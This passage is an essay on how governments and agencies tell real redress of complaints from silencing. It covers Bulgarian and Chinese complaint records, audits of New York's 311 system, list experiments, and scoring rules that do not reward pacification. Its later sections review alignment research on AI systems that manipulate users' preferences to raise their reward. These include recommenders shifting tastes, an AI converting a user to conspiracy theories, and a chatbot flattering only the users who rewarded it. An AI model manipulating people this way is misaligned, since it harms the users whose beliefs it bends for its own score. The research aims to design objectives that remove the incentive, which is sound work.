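This problem is worse for rulers who can punish their critics. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that dictators cannot know whether people worship them or only pretend to. Greek cities sent the Roman emperor Nero every prize they had for lyre playing, the skill he was proudest of, and he concluded that only the Greeks truly listened to music. Wintrobe argues that the more people fear a dictator, the less he knows what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

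*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader. In December 1989 party officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest in another city. He was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

They then use a model to examine whether repression always makes rulers less secure. In the model, crowds always cheer a popular ruler. They may also cheer an unpopular one out of fear, and do so more often when the regime is more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing is costly, though less so in a repressive state, and it prevents any challenge. If he doesn't mobilize, the opposition can remove him, but only if he really is unpopular.

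Suppose that before the crowd gathers, everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular. The opposition will challenge him if, after the cheering, it still thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Repression | Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler they cheer is popular | Cost of mobilizing, relative to the value of power | What happens after the cheering |
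|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 90% | Neither side acts, and the ruler stays |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | The ruler takes a chance, the opposition challenges, and he survives 57% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 20% | The ruler mobilizes and stays |

In the moderate case, for example, the chance that a ruler is popular when people cheer him is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. Gehlbach and colleagues compare this case to Ceauşescu's. A very repressive ruler is safer, because he can easily guard against a threat that may not exist. He can also hold partly competitive elections. If he wins, the opposition takes the result as a sign of real support and doesn't challenge him, although some of these victories come from fraud.

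Wintrobe's conclusion therefore doesn't always hold. But the ruler in the model only wants to know whether people would overthrow him, and he can survive without learning what they are unhappy about.

### Why protest can come without warning

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls hiding what one really wants *preference falsification*. People who dislike their government tend to do this while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that some mind it more than others. Some will therefore speak out sooner.

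Suppose 100 people privately oppose the government. One will protest alone. Two will join once they see two people protesting, and each of the other 97 needs to see a different number, from 3 to 99. The first person protests, but nobody is willing to be second. Then bread prices rise, and one of the two people who needed to see two protesters now needs to see only one. That person joins, which makes two protesters and brings in a third, then a fourth, until all 100 are protesting.

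An honest poll would have found 100 opponents both before and after the price rise. To predict the protest, the government would have had to know how many protesters each person needed to see before joining.

The speed of East Germany's collapse in 1989 surprised many specialists, according to the publisher's description of *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006). Thousands of people left through neighbouring countries that summer and autumn, and crowds gathered in the major cities. Hirschman had originally treated exit (leaving) and voice (protesting) mainly as alternatives, and in most earlier cases emigration had weakened protest at home. But Hirschman (1993) concluded that in 1989 emigration and demonstrations together brought down the East German government.

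The departures probably encouraged protest partly because everyone could see them. A person who had thought few others were unhappy now saw colleagues and neighbours leaving. East Germany was unusual, though, because its citizens could move to a richer and freer German state next door.

### Fewer complaints in Bulgaria

Some communist leaders worried when complaints fell. In 1970 Bulgaria's Communist Party set up an Information-Sociological Center to monitor complaints, rumours and jokes and report on them to the leadership. *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014) recounts how about 2,000 of the center's files, which historians had assumed lost, turned up at the state archive in the 2000s.

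Bulgarians complained about housing, pensions, shops and corrupt officials, usually to an office one or two levels above the one that had refused them. According to Dimitrov, in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013), the share of complaints resolved in the citizen's favour rose from 20–30% in the mid-1970s to as much as 45% in the early 1980s. In internal reports, officials took the growing number of complaints as a sign that people thought complaining was worthwhile. By 1988 the share resolved in the citizen's favour had dropped to 14.5%, and there were half as many complaints as in 1984.

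Todor Zhivkov, the Bulgarian leader who lost power in November 1989, told his chief of staff earlier that year about a provincial official who had set aside a day to receive the public. Nobody came, and the official remarked that either the party had solved everyone's problems or people no longer believed in it.

Opinion polls support the official's second explanation. They showed a steep fall between 1985 and 1988 in how well people thought they were doing, at a time of severe shortages and regular power cuts, so the number of people with something to complain about was probably not falling. Independent organizations gave Bulgarians other outlets when they began to form in 1987 and 1988, but complaints had already started to fall.

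Dimitrov interprets a fall in Chinese complaints between 1984 and 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests, in the same way. The evidence there is weaker because he has no national figures on how many complaints succeeded, so he infers that fewer did from the fall in complaints. A backlog of complaints about the Cultural Revolution was also running out, and these fell from 80% of all complaints in 1982 to 30% in 1986.

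After Tiananmen, China's leaders told officials to answer complaints promptly, and later extended the network of complaint offices to townships and villages. The petition rankings that began in 2004 worked against this effort by giving local officials a reason to stop petitioners from reaching Beijing.

In an interview for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov described complaints and protests as substitutes, with one rising as the other falls. In the survey of 120 Chinese villages, petitions likewise fell after 2005 while confrontations increased. But Dimitrov's figures for China show both rising between 1997 and 2004, complaints from 5.5 million to 13.7 million and mass incidents from 15,000 to 74,000. Mass layoffs in those years gave more people a grievance, which could have increased both. A fall in complaints is therefore more worrying when officials have also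 been granting fewer of them, as in Bulgaria.

### Protests that a government allows

A government can also learn from protest. In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen (2013) uses a formal model and the Chinese case to argue that an authoritarian government may benefit from tolerating, or even encouraging, small protests over narrow economic issues. Without competitive elections or a free press, it has trouble finding out which groups are dangerously discontented and what its local officials are doing. Workers who block a road over unpaid wages take a bigger risk than workers who write a letter, so the government has more reason to believe they are angry.

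In Lorentzen's analysis, such protests should be most common where discontent is moderate. If he is right, a province with no protests could have very low or very high discontent, so the central government should not automatically reward its officials for the lack of protest.

The government learns mainly about grievances it is willing to hear. Workers who would not risk blaming the Party in public may risk blaming a factory owner. Each protest the government tolerates also shows onlookers that other people are unhappy, which is how the crowd of 100 grew.

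### Can surveillance replace complaints?

If a government can watch people and survey them, it may not need them to complain. Bulgaria is good evidence of this. *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information* (Matovski 2024), a review of Dimitrov's later book, reports that Bulgaria's leader, Zhivkov, was very well informed about public discontent and even a plot against him in the Politburo. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, also had an extremely proficient surveillance system.

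Neither man kept power. In the interview, Dimitrov said that Eastern European governments had foreseen 1989 but could not act on what they knew. Their economies were too weak to pay for what people wanted, and people were no longer afraid enough for limited repression to work. According to Matovski, the Bulgarian plotters found the courage to move against Zhivkov only after reading security reports on growing discontent, so the surveillance helped remove him. Victor Shih, writing in an issue edited by Forrat (2020), *Economic Shocks and Authoritarian Stability*, says both governments collapsed because core supporters defected during a long economic crisis. On Dimitrov's account or Shih's, better information alone would not have saved either government.

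Surveillance can therefore warn a ruler about discontent, but it is less useful for finding out what to fix. An informant might report that a man has been criticizing the water authority without mentioning which well he uses. *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era* describes how Soviet leaders combined three sources, none of which was sufficient alone. The KGB tracked political dissent, opinion polls measured general satisfaction, and complaint letters detailed what people wanted the state to provide.

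Each substitute also has its own blind spots. In CCP Watch's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective*, Dimitrov said that people in authoritarian states hide their opinions for fear of punishment, and that communist insiders knew it. Researchers have ways to make honest answers safer, but people have little reason to trust those methods under a government that punishes critics. People who suspect someone is watching them may pretend too. In the minority regions of Bulgaria and China, the authorities recruited too few informants and received few complaints, and resorted to repression and forced assimilation.

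China now has cameras and social media monitoring software, but Dimitrov says it still relies on large numbers of human informants because the automated data often leave people's intentions unclear. More capable AI may reduce that problem, but it would still have to learn from what people were willing to write and censors had left online. If residents had stopped mentioning their wells, software trained on their posts would have little to connect the town with bad water. Corruption would be especially hard to detect if the software relied on reports from local officials, who may leave out complaints about themselves.

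Surveillance can even make future protest harder to predict if police use it to prevent gatherings, for example by obstructing a public square. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) distinguish prevention from suppressing a protest after it starts, and in their model prevention makes protest less predictable.

For some grievances, a government can avoid these problems by measuring the condition itself. Regular tests would show how much solvent is in each well even if every resident were silent or content. But the government can only test for contaminants it has thought of, and it might learn about another only when somebody complains that the water smells odd.

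## How can an observer tell redress from pacification?

Suppose two invented towns, Aldham and Birley, each have 10,000 households with bad wells and receive 500 complaints a year. A year later, both report 250. Aldham's authority has cleaned 5,000 wells, and 5% of the households that still have bad water complain, the same share as before. Birley's wells are no better, but the share of affected households that complain has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. Because the complaint counts are identical, an observer has to test the wells to tell the towns apart.

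In Birley, fewer affected households may feel aggrieved, fewer of those who do may be complaining, or the office may be recording fewer complaints. To find out which, an observer could privately ask 1,000 affected households each year whether they are unhappy with their water and whether they have complained. If 500 are unhappy in both years but the number who complained falls from 50 to 25, something has discouraged households from complaining. If 50 complained in both years, the office is probably failing to record half of the complaints.

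The share of affected households that complain can also fall even if the authority deters nobody from complaining. Suppose that 8% of the households with the 5,000 worst wells complain, and 2% of those with the other 5,000. That is 500 complaints from 10,000 households, or 5%. If the authority cleans the worst wells first, 5,000 affected households remain, and the overall share drops to 2%. The observer therefore has to compare households whose wells are about equally bad.

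An authority that used only one method should leave roughly these traces:

| Method | Bad wells | Affected households that feel aggrieved | Aggrieved households that complain | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | Fewer | Same share of a smaller number | Same share | Inspectors who revisit closed cases find clean water |
| Persuasion | Same | Fewer | Same share | Residents believe things about their water that tests contradict |
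| Distraction | Same | Fewer for a while | Same share | Complaints return when the festival ends |
| Co-optation | Same | Fewer, or the same | Fewer, mainly among organizers and their followers | Former critics hold posts or receive payments |
| Discouragement | Same | Same, or more | Fewer | People abandon forms, complain elsewhere or leave |
| Falsified records | Same | Same | Same share | Residents remember complaints that the office has no record of |

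Real authorities mix methods, so an observer will rarely find one clean pattern.

### Measuring the condition

New York City's non-emergency hotline, 311, does much the same job as Beijing's 12345, and outsiders have audited it many times. One common complaint is about misuse of parking permits, which let city employees park where others may not while on city business. citymeetings.nyc's *Parking permits and issues of misuse in New York City* (2025) records a council hearing at which a speaker said complaints about misuse had risen from 11,000 in 2023 to over 19,000 in 2024. The count can't show whether misuse grew or people reported more of it.

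New York City's corruption watchdog, the Department of Investigation, reports in *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024) that police issued only two summonses in the parking zone around their own headquarters between January and late May 2022. Investigators who visited that December found 35 illegally parked vehicles in and around the zone in one day, 25 of them displaying police permits. The dates differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to believe the zone was nearly free of violations earlier that year.

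Researchers can also compare complaints with other records of a problem. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2017) compares more than 20 million requests with data on building violations, property and residents to study who tends to complain. This comes close to measuring complaints per affected household. But building violations are not fully independent of complaints. Housing inspectors often go where tenants have called, so a building may have few recorded violations just because its tenants never call.

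Even a perfect measure of the condition can't show whether anyone minds it or who deserves credit for a change. A dry year might lower the solvent level in every well even if the authority did nothing.

### Going back to closed cases

When an office closes a case, it claims to have dealt with the problem, and an auditor can check whether it did. *NYCHA Misreported Repair and Maintenance Work, Comptroller Says* (Solis, 2015) describes an audit of New York's public housing agency, which had routinely closed non-emergency repair orders when the tenant was not at home and had under-reported its maintenance backlog by nearly 40%. According to WNYC's *Comptroller: City Too Slow on Rat Complaints*, health inspectors sometimes closed complaints about rats in the same way.

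A reasonable-sounding rule can also lead an office to close cases wrongly. During nine freezing days in early 2026, New Yorkers made more than 30,000 complaints about heat and hot water. The housing department groups complaints from the same building and closes them all when it closes the first one. City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints* (2026) found that 58% were marked as duplicates, and that the department closed nearly 10,000 of these after phoning someone in the building. One call may be enough when one boiler heats everyone, but it can miss a problem in a single apartment. The department closed Nicole Gallan's complaint because another tenant in her Brooklyn building said the heat was back. After City Limits wrote about her apartment, inspectors returned, found that a broken radiator had left her bedroom below the legal temperature, and issued two violations.

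*Eye in the Sky*, by Arnav and Ensari, automated this kind of check. Their software monitored 21 public traffic cameras for illegally parked vehicles, filed 558 complaints over five days and continued monitoring afterward. Police closed 291 complaints (52%) while vehicles were still parked illegally. The researchers' article for Vital City, *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?*, gives the total as 588 and adds that police closed about 9% within a minute, including one after 14 seconds. A new car might sometimes have replaced one that police had moved, but this is very unlikely to have happened within 14 seconds.

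An observer can sometimes detect false claims of redress from the records alone. CBS News reported a City Council finding that the health department had logged 20% of rodent complaints as addressed on dates before anyone submitted them. Streetsblog NYC's *Missing Parking Tickets Raise New Questions About NYPD Handling of 311 Complaints* (2021) suggests also checking whether the tickets that police say they wrote exist. Officers had reported issuing more than 56,000 summonses in response to complaints in one year. If one in five did not exist, more than 10,000 complaints would have gone unaddressed. Impossible dates and missing tickets show that the records are unreliable, but they may not show whether a clerk made a mistake or someone lied.

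An auditor can also survey the people who complained. The New York State Comptroller heard from more than 2,000 people who had complained to 311 about noise, and 83% of them were dissatisfied with how the city had handled it. Only 75 said anyone had measured the noise in their homes. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to answer the survey, so 83% could be too high.

None of these audits covers complaints that nobody filed. An authority that frightened everyone with a difficult problem out of complaining could still pass a re-inspection of every case it closed.

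### People who come back, go higher or leave

Someone who complains again about the same well probably still has bad water. During the cold spell, tenants at one Bronx address called 311 more than 150 times in nine days. A department that treats such calls as duplicates saves work but discards a sign that the first response failed. Complaints to a higher office are a similar sign, and they increased in China's F District even as its response rate rose.

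A fall in repeat complaints may only mean that people have given up, as the phone company's customers did. Repeat complaints can also come from one stubborn person with a weak case.

Departures can make Birley look like Aldham. Suppose that 5,000 Birley households with bad wells move away and their houses stay empty. The town now has 5,000 affected households, 5% of them complain, and its figures match Aldham's. An observer therefore has to count both the bad wells and the people who drink from them, and ask those who left why they went. Outsiders could see signs of discontent in East Germany in 1989 by counting the thousands who left. But people also move for work, and families with the worst water may be too poor to leave.

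### Sending test requests

Auditors can file complaints about problems they have already seen. The city's investigators reported six illegally parked vehicles that displayed permits or substitutes, then waited nearby. Police issued no summonses and closed three of the complaints without visibly responding. Six is a small sample, but City Council investigators had filed 50 such complaints in 2021. In 14 cases no officer came, although the system recorded that police had responded. In the other 36, officers drove past or stopped briefly and did nothing.

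This method can distinguish falsified records from a real response, because the auditor knows what happened in the street. It can't show how many real complaints are valid, because auditors choose only obvious violations.

Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, ran a nationwide test of this kind in China using the "Mayor's Mailbox", a website or email address through which people can contact their city's government. In five rounds in 2012 and 2013, they sent 1,225 letters from invented writers asking about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes and how to start a business. Officials sent helpful replies to 532 letters, or 43%. In earlier American studies, legislators replied to between 19% and 57% of letters, depending partly on the question.

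Another 54 replies were useless. Some, for example, only said that the office had accepted the request. Counting every reply as a success would have raised the rate from 43% to 48%. This difference is small compared with the gap between completing and resolving cases in F District, probably because a question about the minimum wage is easy to answer properly.

The study also left out websites that required an identity card number, which the invented writers did not have. If this requirement deters real people too, the offices that discouraged complaints most may be missing from the results. A helpful answer about poverty relief also doesn't show how the same office would handle a complaint about a demolished house. Distelhorst and Hou argue that the state answers letters partly to keep people writing, because it learns from their letters what is going wrong. A government could answer letters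 for this reason and still stop petitioners at the railway station.

### Asking people who are afraid to answer

Frightened residents may also lie in the private surveys that are supposed to reveal discouragement. A *list experiment* lets them answer without saying what they think. Suppose 15% of residents say they are angry with the water authority when asked directly. A researcher then randomly divides 2,000 other residents into two groups of 1,000. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking". The other sees the same three plus "I am angry with the water authority". Each person says how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

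People who see three statements agree with 1.2 of them on average, and those who see four agree with 1.6. Because the lists were assigned at random, the extra 0.4 should come from the added statement. About 40% of residents are therefore angry, which is 25 percentage points more than said so when asked directly. Anyone who agrees with all four statements still reveals their anger, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept.

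*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method to study support for the Russian president. In January 2015, Russians shown a list of three politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and those whose list also included Vladimir Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported him, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. With about 1,600 respondents, the margin of error put the list estimate between 70% and 91%, so the two figures were statistically indistinguishable.

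By 2021 the gap had grown, possibly because many Russians were now hiding their opposition. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation with placebo lists, which replaced Putin with people Russians have little reason to fear criticizing, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap in points |
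|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | about 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% or 48%, depending on the list | 23 or 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Presumably few Russians were pretending to admire Castro. More likely, people undercount when a list is longer, which lowers the estimated support for whoever was added to it. Frye and colleagues call this *artificial deflation*. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out that some people were pretending.

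Chinese results show larger gaps. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick) reports two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. When asked directly, about 94% supported Xi Jinping and about 90% said the government worked for the people. List experiments put both figures at roughly 65% to 70%. Across all the questions, people overstated their support by an average of 28.5 points. Carter and colleagues treat the list figures as an upper bound on support, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. But if Chinese respondents undercount list items as much as Russians did, most of the gap could disappear, and true support would be higher than the lists imply. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found smaller gaps in trust in the Chinese government, which Carter and colleagues put at 5 to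 14 points.

When Carter and colleagues asked directly, 8% of those unwilling to protest said they were afraid of the consequences. The list estimate was that fear kept nearly 40% of respondents from protesting. Undercounting can't explain this result, because it would have made the list estimate too low. Careless answers could have raised it, because people who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. But Carter and colleagues report that their results changed little when they excluded inattentive respondents. The evidence that people hide fear is therefore stronger than the evidence from the other lists that they hide opposition.

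*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) uses a simpler check. It compares how many people don't answer questions about the government with how many don't answer harmless political ones. The harmless questions serve as a baseline because some people who answer "don't know" really don't know.

None of these methods detects successful persuasion. A resident who truly no longer minds her water will leave the angry statement out of her count, no matter how safe she feels.

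### Grievances with nothing to inspect

No instrument can measure some wrongs afterwards, such as a clerk humiliating a petitioner or a promotion board passing over a qualified woman. If officials treat a whole group unfairly, researchers can test for this by sending matched requests that differ only in who seems to be asking. Distelhorst and Hou randomly varied details in their letters, such as the writer's ethnicity or connections to officials. Such a test could show that officials answer one group less often, but not whether prejudice explains any particular unanswered letter.

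To judge a single case, an independent person has to read the file, hear both sides and decide whether the treatment was fair. An observer can then check whether the office gave true reasons and changed decisions that turned out to be wrong. Two careful observers may still disagree about what fairness required, and a larger survey won't resolve their disagreement.

### When true information ends the complaints

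Honest information, like propaganda, can end complaints without changing the conditions people complained about. After the authority published well tests for the 500 frightened households on the ridge, complaints stopped even though the wells had not changed. This case differs from propaganda because the wells were in fact clean.

When some of a town's wells are clean and others bad, an observer can compare how discontent changes among the households that use each kind. Suppose that each kind supplies half of the households, nobody knows which wells are which, and 20% of households in each group are aggrieved. If the authority publishes an accurate result for every well, the aggrieved share might fall to 2% among households with clean wells and rise to 60% among those with bad ones. A soothing radio campaign might instead lower it to 10% in both groups. The observer can tell the two apart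 because only the accurate results make discontent depend on whether a household's water is clean. Publishing the results also raises the town's average to 31%, so an observer who looked only at the average would prefer the campaign.

If every well is of the same kind, the observer could give a random sample of residents the full test results, the safe limit and the critics' best arguments. If those residents become aggrieved again, their earlier calm depended on not knowing some of this. But if they stay calm, that doesn't prove their grievance was redressed. Residents who accept that the authority can't afford pipes still have solvent in their water, and those who stopped minding it years ago may not react to the results.

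### When officials know the test

A test is informative partly because nobody has manipulated the result. Once a bonus or promotion depends on that result, officials can look for the easiest way to pass, as they did with the complaint count.

New York landlords receive notice before a heat inspection, and a tenant organizer told City Limits that they turn the heat on for the visit. The city has put sensors in some apartments to record the temperature day and night, but a landlord could respond by heating only the rooms that have sensors. The city's Department of Investigation recommended that police attach a photo or other visual proof before they close a parking complaint. That would make it harder to close a complaint without visiting the scene, but an officer could still photograph the empty space beside the illegally parked car.

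The same problem affects the town. If the regional government tests the same 50 wells every year, the authority can fit filters to those 50 and leave the other 9,950 alone. Choosing the wells at random and without warning prevents this. A small random check of closed cases can also catch frequent cheating. If an office falsely closed one in ten of these cases, an auditor who revisits 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false closure.

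Test letters are harder to protect, because officials may learn to recognize them. An office that expects questions about the minimum wage can answer those promptly and go on ignoring disputes. Software could draw finer distinctions, like the chatbot that gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who rewarded it. Auditors would then have to make their requests resemble real disputes, but these requests would take officials far longer to handle than a question about the minimum wage and might delay help to people who need it.

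## Can an objective be written so that pacification does not pay?

Auditors can catch an authority that silences complainants, but the regional government could also remove the incentive to do so, most simply by counting something other than complaints.

### Score the water

Under the complaints formula, the authority could halve *M* by lowering any of four factors. If the regional government counts households with bad wells instead, the score depends only on *N*. Radio campaigns, long forms and lost letters no longer lower it, and the authority has to clean 5,000 of its 10,000 bad wells to halve it.

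China's central government did something similar for rivers, partly because water pollution was causing unrest. In 2003 it began linking local officials' promotions to readings from monitoring stations it had built in the 1990s mainly for research. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, reports that the average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007.

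A station detects only pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so the researchers compared factories just above each station with factories just below. The upstream factories discharged over 57% less organic pollution but were more than 24% less productive, mainly because they had invested in cutting pollution, which does not increase output. This difference in productivity appeared only after 2003, and mostly in cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion. Officials responded to the score but did much less about pollution the stations couldn't detect. They also found quick ways to pass. In December 2017, one city ordered a list of firms to shut temporarily until its three stations met the standard, according to *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), a presentation by the same researchers.

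It also matters which pollutants are measured. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that regulators on the Yangtze concentrated on organic pollution, which left officials little reason to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. A water authority scored on solvent levels would likewise have little reason to test for lead.

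### Use complaints to find bad wells

Complaints can reveal pollution that tests miss. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes firms that discharged wastewater during rain to evade automated monitors. The known cases were typically discovered because residents complained about the smell or colour of the water.

The regional government could therefore keep collecting complaints without rewarding the authority when their number falls. The Housing Ombudsman requires English landlords to have a senior person look for patterns in complaints, and to publish a yearly report on what they improved as a result and which types of complaint they refused to accept.

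However, this arrangement can bring back the old incentive to keep people quiet if each complaint leads to a test and each failed test adds a bad well to the authority's score. If half of these tests find a bad well, deterring 100 callers keeps 50 bad wells out of the count.

The regional government can avoid this by estimating *N* from wells chosen at random. If 60 of 200 sampled wells fail, it estimates that 3,000 of 10,000 are bad, however many people called. Complaints then affect which wells the authority repairs first and which substances the laboratory looks for. A complaint that reveals a new contaminant would still worsen the score once testing began, so the authority might need a year or two to deal with the contaminant before it counted towards the score. Even then, officials may dislike complaints because they are embarrassing and create work.

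### Let someone else take the reading

Random tests are little use if the authority can alter the results. He and colleagues found that the productivity gap between factories upstream and downstream of monitoring stations was especially large at automated stations, where readings are harder to manipulate. They infer that officials had been altering the readings at manual stations, which would have reduced the need to clean up the factories upstream.

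In the town, an outside laboratory could choose the wells, take the samples and publish the results. The regional government should not control the laboratory either, because it may also want good news. But independence has limits. The automated stations gave officials a stronger reason to clean the water that the stations measured, but no reason to clean the water downstream. Whoever funds the laboratory or appoints its director can also put pressure on it.

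All three proposals work best when a laboratory can measure the problem. A system that recommends articles or gives advice has to learn what people want, and it may change what they want in the process. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that don't reward such changes.

### Ignore gains made by changing people

The authority's action can affect complaints through the water or through residents' attitudes. The water also affects attitudes, since bad water makes people angry. Under an ordinary objective, the authority gets credit for a fall in complaints by any of these routes.

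In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving an action credit for only some of the ways it affects the objective. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like, as may be true of people's political beliefs. To score an action, the designer removes the arrows leading into the delicate part of the causal diagram and sets that part to what it would have been under some default action, such as doing nothing.

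In the earlier example of the town with 500 complaints, half of the 10,000 affected households feel aggrieved. Cleaning 5,000 wells reduces the count to 250, and the authority gets credit for the whole reduction. A radio campaign that halves the share of aggrieved households also reduces the actual count to 250. But the scoring formula keeps that share at one half, so the scored count stays at 500 and the authority gets no credit for the campaign.

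*Agent Incentives* (2021) applies similar reasoning to a recommender system. If what the system shows users affects their opinions, and their opinions affect what they click, the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions removes that incentive, though the system can still gain by showing users what they like.

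Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to a change in the delicate state even though it has no incentive to cause one.

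They also tested the method on simulated users of a recommender. It slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. An authority that earned no credit for discouraging complainants might still discourage them by closing its complaints desk to save money for pipes.

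Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. Two recent chatbot experiments give some reason for doubt. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations designed to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient had effects that persisted for 14 days. This shows that values can be manipulated, which the method allows for. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is more relevant to stability because its chatbot was not meant to persuade. Conversations of up to ten minutes still shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale. The shift had receded by the next task, so it may matter little unless people make a decision during the conversation.

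The method's greatest drawback for the town is that it also ignores good changes in attitudes. The authority would get no credit for showing the 500 frightened households on the ridge that their wells are clean, although this redresses their grievance. Somebody would have to decide which changes in belief should count and estimate how residents would have felt if the authority had done nothing. Experiments generally cannot identify such effects over several steps, so the estimate would depend on assumptions or a simulation.

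### Judge the result by earlier preferences

Another option is to ask what residents would have thought of the result before the authority influenced them. In the case of the radio comedies that mocked complainers, the regional government could judge the authority's record by what residents wanted before the first broadcast, so the authority would gain nothing from the comedies.

Relying on residents' earlier preferences works badly if they had already adapted to poor conditions. By those preferences, the government programme that led Nussbaum's villagers to ask for clean water would have looked like a nuisance. People can also change their minds for good reasons, and a system that holds them to an old view may prevent that.

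Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk, which they call *value lock-in*. In their model, each person has an AI assistant with a picture of that person's values, and relying on the assistant pulls the person's values towards that picture. Social conditions also change, and people learn from experience which values suit them.

Suppose the values best suited to social conditions move 1 unit a year and people close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. Ignoring chance and the influence of neighbours, people end up trailing by 10 units. Now add an assistant that pulls them a tenth of the way towards its picture of them each year. If it corrects only 1% of the error in that picture annually, the model's equations imply that people eventually trail by 110 units. If it corrects half, they trail by 12, and the picture is only 2 units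 behind them. People in the model keep using an assistant that agrees with them, even if both have fallen behind social conditions.

The model assumes that conditions determine which values suit people best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty, so lagging behind it is not always bad. But the example shows why an objective based on earlier preferences needs regular updating, and each update may include changes in preferences that the system itself caused.

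### Ask people how they want to change

People have preferences about their own preferences, called *meta-preferences*. Franklin and colleagues note that some people have sexist or racist instincts and wish they did not. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a causal diagram cannot separate welcome from unwelcome influence unless we know people's meta-preferences. They suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item might change them and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

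The authority could ask the town's residents whether they would like accurate test results, help with anxiety, or ten years of comedies mocking people who complain. Many would presumably accept the test results and refuse the comedies. Some people object to being influenced at all. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and that some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

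Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences before obtaining their consent. The authority's comedies might teach residents to admire people who don't mind bad water, and residents might then ask for help becoming like them. People also predict their own wishes poorly. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that users of a behaviour-change system weakened their regimen while expecting to strengthen it again soon. A designer would have to choose whether the objective should follow users' behaviour or their stated intentions.

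Consent also covers less than it may seem to. A resident who agrees to take a course on worrying less about the water hasn't agreed to go without clean water.

### Eight ways to judge a changing person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems that can change people. In its formal setting, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Every cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every version the person could become.

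In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100 each time, but after the first time he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob's rating at each moment counts, showing him the theories three times is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. If only his final view counts, it is worth 300, so the system also converts him. If only his initial view counts, it is worth −300, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, this last objective would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

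| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
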